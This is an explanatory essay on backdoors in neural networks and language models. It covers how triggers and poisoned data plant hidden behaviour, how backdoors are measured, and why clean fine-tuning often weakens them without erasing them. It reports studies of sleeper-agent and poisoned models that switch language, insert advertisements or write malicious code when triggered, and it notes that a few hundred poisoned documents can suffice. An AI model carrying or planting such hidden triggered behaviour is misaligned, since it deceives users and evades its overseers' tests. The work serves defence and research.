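# Why hidden backdoors are hard to remove from large neural networks, and what a clean-data guarantee can show

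## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and what counts as removing it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour stored in the network's weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance the input describes. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Many organisations download or adapt large networks that somebody else trained, often without seeing the original training data, so a backdoor that one party plants can reach many others.

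In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor attack to 2017. Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. Later researchers applied the idea to language models, where the triggered behaviour can be any kind of text. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) mentions hostile language, targeted refusals and malicious code.

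### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the units after it, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them over many small steps.

At each step a program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that really came next. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

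new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The loss covers only the examples in the batch, so if none of them contains a trigger, the loss does not measure how the network would respond to one.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to a smaller set of prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

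### A model that switches to German

Suppose a model answers English questions in English, except that it answers in German whenever the question contains the word "larkspur". The word is the trigger, and the switch to German is the backdoor behaviour. This harmless example is close to a real experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues gave an open model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its text from English to German after a phrase of three Latin-looking words. They favoured this behaviour because it is easy to measure and because greater capability does not in itself raise a model's score on it.

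Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a model with two policies. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if *x* contains *T*, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

In the simplest case, an input is triggered if it contains *T*. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) replaces this test with a general rule *V*, which assigns 1 to every triggered input and 0 to all others. Kaneko calls *V* the verifier, but "trigger condition" is plainer. For the German model, *V* checks for one word. It could also check for a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words. Endless different triggers can meet such a condition, so blocking the ones already seen helps the defender little.

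The behaviour can also be subtle. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI research programme on backdoors in 2020. It included language models that answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), notes that these models went beyond the advertisements in their training data and wrote new ones to suit the question.

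Researchers measure the strength of a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented* (2026) gives it as an average over test inputs:

ASR = E[ 1( F′(τ(x)) = y_atk(x) ) ]

Here F′ is the backdoored model, τ(x) is the input with the trigger inserted, y_atk(x) is the output the attacker wants, and 1(·) equals 1 when the model's output on τ(x) matches y_atk(x) and 0 otherwise. To measure the attack success rate for the German model, one would insert "larkspur" into a thousand English questions and count the German answers. If there are 970, the rate is 0.97.

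A high attack success rate does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor. If an attack is meant to make a model switch to German, a model that always answers in German has a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor, because its behaviour does not depend on a trigger. Papers therefore also report clean accuracy, but they define it differently. Souly and colleagues define it as the share of texts without the trigger in which the model does not switch languages, while other papers usually define it as the share of ordinary questions the model answers correctly. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a similar but wrong phrase on which the model does not switch.

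A network may learn a looser trigger condition than its maker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with a five-token trigger by replacing it with random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, while another model family responded much less to such fragments. There was no clear pattern by size. This looseness helps anyone searching for a backdoor, because an approximate version of the trigger may be enough to expose it.

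However, finding a trigger does not prove that someone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from normal data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these shortcuts "natural" trojans ("trojan" is their word for a backdoor) and concede that such shortcuts make the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear.

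### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor can enter a model by at least four routes:

- Poisoned data: somebody adds chosen examples to the training data, and normal training on the mixture plants the behaviour.
- An inherited base model: a developer starts from an earlier model that already has the backdoor.
- A direct edit of the weights: somebody with access to a trained model changes the numbers themselves.
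- The randomness used in training: somebody controls the random numbers that training draws on, and through them the weights that come out.

The routes overlap, since an inherited backdoor must have entered the earlier model somehow. The list is incomplete; NIST, for example, also includes tampering with the network's structure.

Poisoning has been studied the most, and it can take very little data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to make models of every tested size, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish when triggered. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) showed that fine-tuned models can inherit a backdoor from a tampered base model. They performed like untampered models on the task but still reacted to the trigger word. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes later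 methods that write a backdoor into a finished model much as one would write in a fact, and reports that these backdoors survive subsequent fine-tuning.

Evidence for planting backdoors through the randomness in training is more theoretical. NIST describes an attack through dropout, which switches off random units during training, but the attack aimed to lower accuracy on chosen classes and used no trigger. For actual backdoors, Kaneko points to mathematical constructions, including one by Goldwasser and colleagues that no efficient test can detect.

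### Detecting, recovering, suppressing, erasing

"Dealing with" a backdoor can mean any of four things. Detection establishes that the model has a backdoor. Recovering the trigger condition means finding out what activates it. Suppression stops the behaviour from showing but leaves it recoverable, while erasure destroys what the weights had stored. Kaneko warns that reconstructing the condition is different from detecting a backdoor, eliciting one trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying the condition. In everyday use, people tend to conflate the four and can mistake success at one for success at another.

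An auditor can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. For example, a statistical test on the weights of the German model might class it as backdoored. A cautious owner will then stop using the model. But the test only labels the model as a whole and doesn't identify the trigger word, "larkspur", so an owner who wants to keep using the model doesn't know what to filter for.

Researchers have recovered part of a backdoor's trigger without finding a way to remove the backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is, and to ignore any wrong suggestion from the user. The backdoor made the model agree with whatever the user had suggested after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" appeared. Khilar then compared the model's weights with those of the trusted base model and a few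 clean fine-tuned ones, without running the suspect model. This method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Yet when Khilar reset every weight that the method had examined to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The changes to those weights were evidently not the only cause of the behaviour, and may not have been a cause at all. The method also returned only one token of the phrase, leaving the auditor to work out the rest.

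Suppression can work without any of the others. The operator of the German model could add a filter that discards any German answer to an English question and asks the model again. Users would never see the backdoor, and the operator would not need to know that it existed or which word triggered it. The weights would not change, so anyone who copied them without the filter would still get the backdoor.

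Changing the weights can also suppress a backdoor without removing it, which is harder to notice. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a very low attack success rate after a defence does not establish that the backdoor is gone, because an attacker may be able to reactivate it from remaining traces. The paper therefore tests treated models by trying to restore the backdoor. This suggests a practical definition of erasure, which nobody can observe directly. If the backdoor is gone, restoring it should take about as much effort as planting it in a model that never had it.

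Erasure can also succeed without detection. Suppose the owner of the German model trains it further on a large English corpus for unrelated reasons, and this happens to erase the rule about "larkspur". The owner cannot claim to have removed the backdoor, because without knowing the trigger word, they cannot measure the attack success rate before and after the training.

Kim and colleagues formally define removal by two conditions, where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after treatment and τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger added. First, the treated model should respond to a triggered prompt as the original model responded to the same prompt without the trigger, p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x). Second, its responses to ordinary prompts should stay the same, p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x). The second condition excludes treatments that damage the model. In their experiments, for example, simply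 deleting a backdoor's internal signal also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests.

This definition assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, so the defender must first detect the backdoor and recover the trigger. It also compares only outputs, so a model with a well-suppressed backdoor satisfies it just as a model with no backdoor does. In a review of several years of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Treatment reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

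### Why accuracy tests say little

There is little reason to expect a backdoored model to score worse than a clean one on standard tests. Let *q* be the share of test questions that contain the trigger. If the backdoored model and its clean counterpart agree on all the other questions, their accuracy can differ by at most *q*. Suppose the trigger is the word "larkspur" and it occurs in one question in a million. A test of 10,000 questions then has about a 99 per cent chance (0.999999 to the power of 10,000) of not containing it, and in that case the two models get identical scores even if the attack success rate is 1.

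Real backdoored and clean models do not agree perfectly, but they come close. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard benchmarks on a version of their German-switching model that had seen five batches of poisoned text in a training run of about 143,000 batches. No score differed from the clean model's by more than 0.01. The largest gap was on a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 0.230 to 0.220. When the team remeasured the clean model on that test, its score differed from the published value by 0.015. The effect of a backdoor of this kind on benchmark scores is too small to distinguish from ordinary evaluation noise.

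Testing more inputs doesn't help much either. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the vocabulary of Khilar's main model allows about 6 × 10^18 sequences of that length. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's length has to consider other lengths too. Loose trigger conditions shrink the search, but an auditor can't count on the condition being loose.

### Two reassuring claims

Ordinary tests reveal little about whether a model has a backdoor, so people who vouch for a model tend to point to how it was made. Two such claims need to be checked against the evidence.

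Further training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, in which Hubinger and colleagues put backdoored language models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour), and the backdoors survived. Souly and colleagues, though, found that the attack success rate of their German backdoor fell slowly as clean training went on, and they think such training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes backdoors from data poisoning as easily overwritten by later fine-tuning, which is too strong as a general statement.

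The other claim is that a model has no backdoor if an audit of its training data found nothing planted there. Such an audit mainly checks for poisoned data. It cannot reveal later edits to the weights, and it covers an inherited base model only if it includes that model's data and history. It may also miss some poisoning, since Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned set responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

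## Why can training on clean data leave a backdoor in place?

A gradient step changes a weight only if changing that weight would alter the loss on the batch. Clean examples contain no trigger, so clean training may not correct a weight that matters only when the trigger is present. You can check this by hand in a linear model with three weights. In deep networks, clean training often weakens a backdoor without removing it.

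### A model with three weights

Suppose a model scores each input by multiplying three features by three weights and adding the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

A positive score puts the input in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. The third feature, x₃, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 in every clean example. Poisoned training has left the model with weights (2, −1, 10). The clean input (−1, 1, 0) scores −2 − 1 + 0 = −3. With the trigger, it becomes (−1, 1, 1) and scores −2 − 1 + 10 = 7, so its class changes.

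The owner now trains the model on clean data. With the squared loss ½(score − target)², the gradient for one example is

(score − target) × (x₁, x₂, x₃)

Since x₃ is 0 in every clean example, the third component of the gradient is always 0. Training may change the first two weights, but w₃ stays at 10 no matter how many steps it runs. The same is true for any loss that depends only on the score, because the third component of its gradient also has the factor x₃. The clean loss is identical whether w₃ is 10, 0 or −500, so clean data contain no information about what w₃ should be.

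Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the general case for linear models trained by gradient descent. The weights can be split into independent directions, and the weights along each one change at a speed that depends on how large the training inputs are in that direction. If the inputs have no component along a direction, the weights there keep their starting values indefinitely. Advani and Saxe call these directions a "frozen subspace". They were studying why large networks generalise well, and their frozen values are random starting weights, but training would leave a weight planted in this subspace unchanged for the same reason.

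Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied how backdoors are planted in the same kind of model. In their setting, clean data fill only part of the input space, and the trigger shifts an input in a direction in which clean data never vary. They proved that poisoning can then succeed even when the poisoned examples make up a vanishingly small share of the training set, as long as there are enough of them. None of the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples, however much of it the learner has.

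Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever the gradient. For a weight with zero gradient, the rule is

new w₃ = (1 − ηλ) × old w₃

where λ is the decay setting. With a learning rate η of 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, each step removes one part in five million. After 3,000 steps w₃ has shrunk by about 0.06 per cent, from 10 to 9.994. Halving it would take about 3.5 million steps.

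Language models contain a close counterpart of w₃. Each token has an input embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token occurs. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if a model keeps separate tables for input and output tokens, a training step without a given token can change that token's input embedding only through weight decay. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, using OLMoE, a model with a public training corpus. They found 251 tokens with input embeddings close to zero, and none of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus. Nearly all of the 251 embeddings had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², roughly what decay alone predicts.

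How much an unused weight decays depends on the sum of ηλ over all steps. Liu and colleagues put this sum at 26 to 27 for all of OLMoE's pretraining. For the 3,000 fine-tuning steps above, it is 0.0006. Weight decay can therefore shrink an unused weight to almost zero over a full pretraining run, but it barely shrinks one during a short fine-tune.

### When clean data contain a trace of the trigger

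Real clean data may contain something a little like the trigger. Suppose x₃ is now faintly present in clean examples but uncorrelated with the other features and with the target, so that its product with each of them averages to zero. Only one term of the average gradient for w₃ is left:

average gradient for w₃ = w₃ × m

Here m is the mean square of x₃, the average of x₃² over the clean data. Each step multiplies w₃ by (1 − ηm), and the weight halves in about

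ln 2 / (η × m) steps, where ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

At a learning rate of 0.1, if the feature's mean square is 1, the weight drops below half its starting value on the seventh step. If the mean square is 0.0001, halving takes about 69,000 steps. A feature has that mean square if it appears at size 1 in one example in 10,000, or at size 0.01 in every example.

The attack success rate may not show this decline. The triggered input (−1, 1, 1) keeps its positive score until w₃ falls below 3, which takes about 120,000 steps at the slower speed. Until then the attack on this input always works, even after w₃ has shrunk by more than half. If w₃ had started at 4 instead of 10, the attack would have failed after about 29,000 steps.

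For a trigger word, the mean square is how often the word occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it. Under plain gradient descent with squared loss, the model learns what follows a token at a speed proportional to that token's frequency. In ordinary text, the *k*-th most common word is roughly 1/*k* as frequent as the most common one. With their step size, the error in predicting what follows the *k*-th word halves in about 0.7 × *k* steps, or 7,000 steps for the ten-thousandth word. If "larkspur" occasionally appears in clean English text, followed by more English, training corrects the German-switching model, but slowly.

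This calculation does not carry over to Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so a small gradient can produce a step of normal size. Kunstner and Bach use sign descent as a simple stand-in, which moves every weight by the same amount η and takes only the direction from the gradient. If each step used the whole clean dataset, sign descent at η = 0.1 would take w₃ from 10 to 5 in 50 steps, whether the mean square was 1 or 0.0001. With small batches the gain is less certain, because a feature that occurs in one example in 10,000 is missing from most batches. If the feature never occurs, sign descent leaves w₃ at 10, as plain gradient descent does, so under such optimisers it matters a great deal whether the trigger is rare in the clean data or absent.

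### One clean step in a deep network

A deep network usually has no single weight for the trigger, so one has to ask how a clean step changes the behaviour as a whole. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measure the behaviour by a backdoor loss: the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the backdoor's output on triggered inputs. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. If G_cl is the gradient of the clean loss and G_bd the gradient of the backdoor loss, one clean step changes the backdoor loss by about

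−η × (G_bd · G_cl)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the clean step also lowers the backdoor loss and so strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the backdoor stays the same to a first approximation.

All three outcomes can occur in the three-weight model. Suppose the owner trains on the single clean example (−1, 1, 0), which currently scores −3, and takes one step at a learning rate of 0.1. The result depends on the target score:

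| Target for the clean example | Clean gradient | Triggered score after the step | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (2, −2, 0) | 7.4 | strengthened |
| −3 | (0, 0, 0) | 7.0 | untouched |
| −5 | (−2, 2, 0) | 6.6 | eroded |

The weight w₃ is 10 in every row. The triggered score changes because clean training moves the weights on the triggered input's ordinary features. If training towards −5 continues until the model fits the example, the triggered score settles at 5, so the backdoor is weaker but still works. A target below −10 would eventually flip the triggered input's class back, but w₃ would still be 10, so the backdoor would be suppressed rather than erased.

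The inner product can be close to zero because the two gradients are at right angles, which is more likely in larger networks, or because the clean gradient is itself tiny, as happens when the model already fits the clean data well. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) gives some support for the second explanation in image classifiers. It tracks the clean loss and the backdoor loss during ordinary fine-tuning, and reports that models often stay in a "backdoor region" where the backdoor loss remains low. Fine-tuning lowers only the clean loss, which can be low even while the model stays in that region.

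### Why shared weights make erosion common

An early explanation of why backdoors survive fine-tuning depends on the backdoor using separate neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) argues that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, so changing their weights would not reduce the loss during fine-tuning. A dormant neuron corresponds to x₃ in the three-weight model. The paper notes that fine-tuning does update neurons that both clean inputs and the backdoor trigger activate.

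Its results for fine-tuning alone only partly fit the idea of silent neurons. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99 to 92 per cent in a traffic-sign detector, from 77 to 43.5 per cent in a speech recogniser, and from 100 per cent to zero in a face recogniser. If the face backdoor had depended entirely on silent neurons, fine-tuning could not have removed it. Either those neurons were not quite silent on clean faces, or the backdoor also relied on weights that ordinary recognition uses.

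Language models show this sharing more directly. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose makers deliberately included a harmless backdoor in pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase switches English text to French or German. The team swapped the activity of each attention head, a component that carries information from one token position to another, between runs with the real trigger and runs with a fake one. They ranked the heads by how much the swap changed the output, then ranked them in the same way for ordinary changes of language, without a trigger.

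In each of three model sizes, three to six of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language. Chance alone would give almost no overlap. The backdoor seems to reuse components that the model already had for choosing a language.

The sharing is not complete, though. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the layers of the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal. For much of the middle of the network, simple classifiers that recognise French text still label the model's internal state as English, yet corrupting that state stops the switch to French. The last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63 per cent of the measured effect.

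Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. They concede that this representation is poorly defined in the relevant layers, so the geometry is uncertain. If they are right, clean training could well disturb both ends of the signal's path and leave the middle unchanged. Neither study fine-tuned the models to test this.

Sharing explains why clean training affects a backdoor, but the training could still either weaken or strengthen it. It probably tends to weaken it, because the two behaviours require different outputs from similar inputs. For the German-switching model, an English question containing "larkspur" is much like any other English question. Training that makes English answers more likely after English questions will therefore tend to make them more likely after the triggered question too, unless the model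 separates the two cases very cleanly.

Zhan and colleagues measured gradients that support the same conclusion. They gave coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights a backdoor triggered by a comment in the code. At all three sizes, the inner product of the backdoor gradient and the gradient on ordinary coding examples was negative, so the formula predicts erosion. Fine-tuning did erode the backdoors heavily, but some of the behaviour survived in every model.

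### Two factors associated with survival

The formula suggests two properties that might help a backdoor survive. One is its strength, meaning how low the backdoor loss is before clean training starts. The other is what Zhan and colleagues call gradient compatibility, the component of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

Here ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. A clean step initially strengthens the backdoor if compatibility is positive and weakens it if compatibility is negative.

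To test the effects of strength and compatibility separately, the team compared variants of a backdoored model in which one factor varied while the other stayed within a narrow range. They then fine-tuned all the variants on clean data in the same way. When compatibility was close to zero, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23 per cent for the weakest backdoors to up to 95 per cent for the strongest. In two further comparisons, each at a roughly fixed strength, the rate generally rose with compatibility.

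The attack success rate before fine-tuning does not reliably show how strong a backdoor is, because it stops rising at 100 per cent while the backdoor loss can keep falling. The plain backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model had a success rate of 100 per cent and a backdoor loss of only about 0.00002, yet it lost most of its success during fine-tuning. Similarly, the three-weight model misclassifies (−1, 1, 1) whether w₃ is 4 or 10, but fine-tuning takes much longer to wear down the larger weight.

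These results show an association, which Zhan and colleagues interpret cautiously. Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so the comparisons could not fully separate them. The comparisons also used an earlier data split, in which some examples used to prepare the models also appeared in the clean fine-tuning set. This overlap might have made compatibility look more informative than it would be on unfamiliar data.

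An owner must know the trigger to measure either factor, just as they must to measure the attack success rate. An owner who only suspects a backdoor therefore cannot use these factors to predict whether fine-tuning will remove it.

### Where the linear picture fails

In the three-weight model, x₃ is fixed by whether the trigger is present, but a deep network computes its own features, and training can change how it does so. Earlier layers might stop turning "larkspur" into the internal signal that a later layer uses. The German answers would then stop, even though the later layer's weights hadn't changed. Surviving weights therefore don't prove that the backdoor still works, though further training might reconnect them to the trigger.

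Text triggers also tend to be made of ordinary tokens. The French trigger in Gaperon is three words long, or nine tokens. Kulumba and colleagues found that five of the six possible word orders activated the backdoor at least 96 per cent of the time. Clean text may well contain many of the same tokens, even if it never contains the three words together. The embeddings of those tokens then receive gradients, unlike w₃, and so do the layers that combine them. The gradient for the whole backdoor is therefore unlikely to be exactly zero in such a network, and more likely to be weak or inconsistent.

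Clean training can also change a backdoor's output even if the trigger never appears in the data. Each training step adjusts the scores of every token in the model's vocabulary, including those absent from the batch. Fine-tuning on English text therefore lowers the scores of German words. With plain gradient descent, this effect shrinks as the words become improbable. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proved that with sign descent, the score of a token that never occurs falls by the learning rate η at every step, however improbable the token becomes.

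RMSProp, an optimiser closely related to Adam, has a milder form of the same bias. If a token appears at regular intervals equal to the optimiser's memory, its predicted probability settles at about 77 per cent of its true frequency. If the intervals are ten times as long, that share is about 3 per cent. Kar found an even larger bias for rare tokens when tokens appeared at random times, as they do in real training.

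This might weaken backdoors whose output is rare in clean data, such as a switch to German. However, Kar did not study backdoors, and the proofs concern a model that predicts overall word frequencies without using context. Part of the fall in scores is the same for every token, and that part does not change the tokens' probabilities. A backdoor that raises the scores of German words strongly enough in one context could outweigh a general fall in those scores.

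The first-order formula describes a single small step. Clean fine-tuning in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues took 3,000 steps, and both gradients change from step to step. The attack success rate rose and fell during training instead of declining smoothly. A backdoor that the first clean step would strengthen may therefore still weaken later, and one that starts to weaken may stop weakening before it is gone.

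## Does a larger network make a backdoor harder to remove?

Nobody has shown that a backdoor is harder to remove from a larger network. People who believe it is tend to mix three claims: that a large network has room for a second behaviour, that it is easier to poison, and that it keeps a backdoor longer under clean training. Mathematical results support the first claim, although small networks have room too. Experiments show that poisoning a larger model takes no more poisoned documents than poisoning a smaller one, at least for one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. The evidence conflicts on whether larger networks keep a backdoor longer.

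### Room for a second behaviour

A network can hold a backdoor only if some setting of its weights produces both the normal behaviour and the triggered one. Manoj and Blum measure this room with a number that they call memorisation capacity. Take a task with two classes, a true rule *h\** that labels every input correctly, and a collection *H* of rules that the learner can choose from. For a neural network, *H* contains every rule that some setting of the weights can produce. The memorisation capacity is the largest number *k* of separate, non-empty sets of inputs for which the following holds:

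for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some rule *h* in *H* gives label bᵢ to every input in set *i*, and agrees with *h\** on real data with probability 1.

The sets are irrelevant to the task because a real input falls into them with probability zero. The learner can label them in any way without changing the result of any test on real data.

The three-weight model has a capacity of at least 1, because inputs with x₃ = 1 form an irrelevant set. A large w₃ puts that whole set in one class or the other, depending on its sign. Manoj and Blum prove that if a linear model has *d* weights and its data span only *s* dimensions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*.

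Two theorems connect this capacity to backdoors. If the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, enough poisoned examples will plant a backdoor. If it is zero, no poisoning attack can succeed. With a capacity of at least *k*, an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once. The theorems assume that neither class is rare, that *H* contains the true rule, and that the learner picks a rule that makes the fewest errors on its training data. An attack succeeds only if some rule in *H* fits the clean and poisoned examples without error.

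Capacity is zero when, for example, the inputs are points spread evenly over a disc and each rule divides the disc by a straight line through its centre. Turning the true line by one degree mislabels two thin wedges, which together contain one real input in 180. Any other line through the centre also mislabels some real inputs, so no rule of this kind can contain a backdoor and still label every real input correctly. Manoj and Blum prove a general version for any number of dimensions. Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that leave clean behaviour perfectly intact, and an attacker might settle for one that slightly reduces accuracy.

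The capacity can be above zero even when real data cover the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true rule switches class twice, and the learner's rules can switch up to ten times. The capacity is then at least (10 − 2)/2 = 4, because each spare pair of switches can change the class at one isolated point, which a random input hits with probability zero. This capacity exists because the learner can represent more than the task needs.

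If a larger network can reproduce every rule of a smaller one, its capacity is by definition at least as high. But a single backdoor needs a capacity of only 1, and the smallest backdoored model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested had just 270 million weights. Capacity above 1 allows more backdoors, but the theorems do not cover how later clean training affects them.

### Why a random trigger can work

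Manoj and Blum prove that in a linear model with enough spare dimensions, an attacker can use a random direction for the backdoor, without knowing which directions the clean data leave unused. Suppose that the clean data occupy 100 of 10,000 dimensions. On average, 1 per cent of a random direction's squared length lies within those 100 dimensions, and the share is almost always between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The other 99 per cent lies in the 9,900 dimensions that the clean data don't occupy.

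The remaining 1 per cent matters because a trigger is supposed to leave an input's true class unchanged. Since it is a share of squared length, the trigger moves the input within the data's dimensions by about a tenth of the trigger's full length. That cannot change the true class if every real input lies further than this from the boundary between the classes. The distance from the boundary to the nearest real input is the margin, γ. The theorem requires

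d ≥ c × s × log(s/δ) / γ²

where *c* is a constant and δ is the probability that the attack fails. If the same data sat in a million dimensions, the trigger would move inputs within the data's dimensions by only a hundredth of its length, so a much smaller margin would be enough.

A linear model has one weight for each input dimension, but a language model can gain billions of weights without any change in its input. The theorem therefore does not show that random phrases become better triggers as language models grow.

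A model's capacity to learn a backdoor also depends on how it is trained. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that must classify every example with a safe margin while keeping the length of its weight vector below a fixed limit. If the triggers are no larger than the margin and there are enough poisoned examples, no permitted weights fit the training set, and this failure is a sign of possible poisoning. A learner with the same number of weights but no limit on their length may fit the poisoned set perfectly.

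In these theorems, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the learner's rules can be. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) removed much of this requirement in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, by proving that a single planted example can be enough, with high probability, for linear models and a common type of deep network. The attacker must know the training procedure, the number of training examples, and bounds on the inputs and outputs. For deep networks, the attacker must also know how sharply the output can change near the planted example. The paper did not study whether a data filter would detect that example.

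### The near-orthogonality argument

One argument that a larger network makes a backdoor harder to remove assumes that the clean gradient and the backdoor gradient point in random directions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in a parameter space with *n* dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, and a cosine of 0 means a right angle. With 8 billion weights, the typical cosine is about 0.000011, which puts the angle within a thousandth of a degree of 90. Clean training would then hardly affect the backdoor. Over 3,000 equal steps in random directions, the weights would move along a fixed backdoor gradient by about √3,000 × 0.000011, or 0.0006 of the length of one step. In a larger network, they would move even less.

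The arithmetic is correct for random directions, but gradients are not random. In the three-weight model, the gradient for each example points along the input or directly away from it. The cosine between the gradients for the clean input (−1, 1, 0) and the triggered input (−1, 1, 1) is therefore 2/√6, or about 0.82, ignoring the sign. Adding 1,000 weights for features that are 0 in both inputs leaves this cosine unchanged, although two random directions in the larger space would have a typical cosine of 0.03. The cosine falls only if the added weights respond to one input and not the other. If 98 features switched on with the trigger instead of one, it would be 0.14. A larger network would therefore protect a backdoor in this way only if it used its extra weights to separate the two behaviours.

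Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor would survive clean training if the clean and backdoor gradients were at exact right angles. Their proof assumes that the network's output changes linearly with its weights, so the first-order argument for a single clean step holds exactly for all of clean training.

Zhang and colleagues measured much less extreme angles. In one experiment they trained an image classifier on poisoned data for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and then on clean data for 100. The angle was about 71 degrees after the first stage and 73 after the second. These angles have cosines of about 0.3, whereas the typical cosine for random directions in a network of that type, which has about 11 million weights, would be 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat angles of around 70 degrees as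 orthogonal in practice. The attack still succeeded every time after the clean training, so this backdoor survived even though the gradients were much further from perpendicular than the argument assumes.

Measurements in language models also differ from what random directions would give. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a cosine of 0.20 between the clean and backdoor gradients for a simple poisoned trigger. They took the gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs, which have far fewer dimensions than the weights, so random directions would also have a larger cosine there than among the weights.

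Zhan and colleagues used gradients over the weights themselves. The component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was −0.121 in their 3-billion-weight model, −0.079 at 7 billion and −0.135 at 30 billion, with no sign of shrinking as the models get larger. If the directions were random, the clean gradient would need a length of about 6,600 in the two smaller models and 23,000 in the largest to give components of that size. Fine-tuning recipes commonly cap this length at 1.

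### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

Larger models usually train on more text, which could weaken the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient pretraining, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

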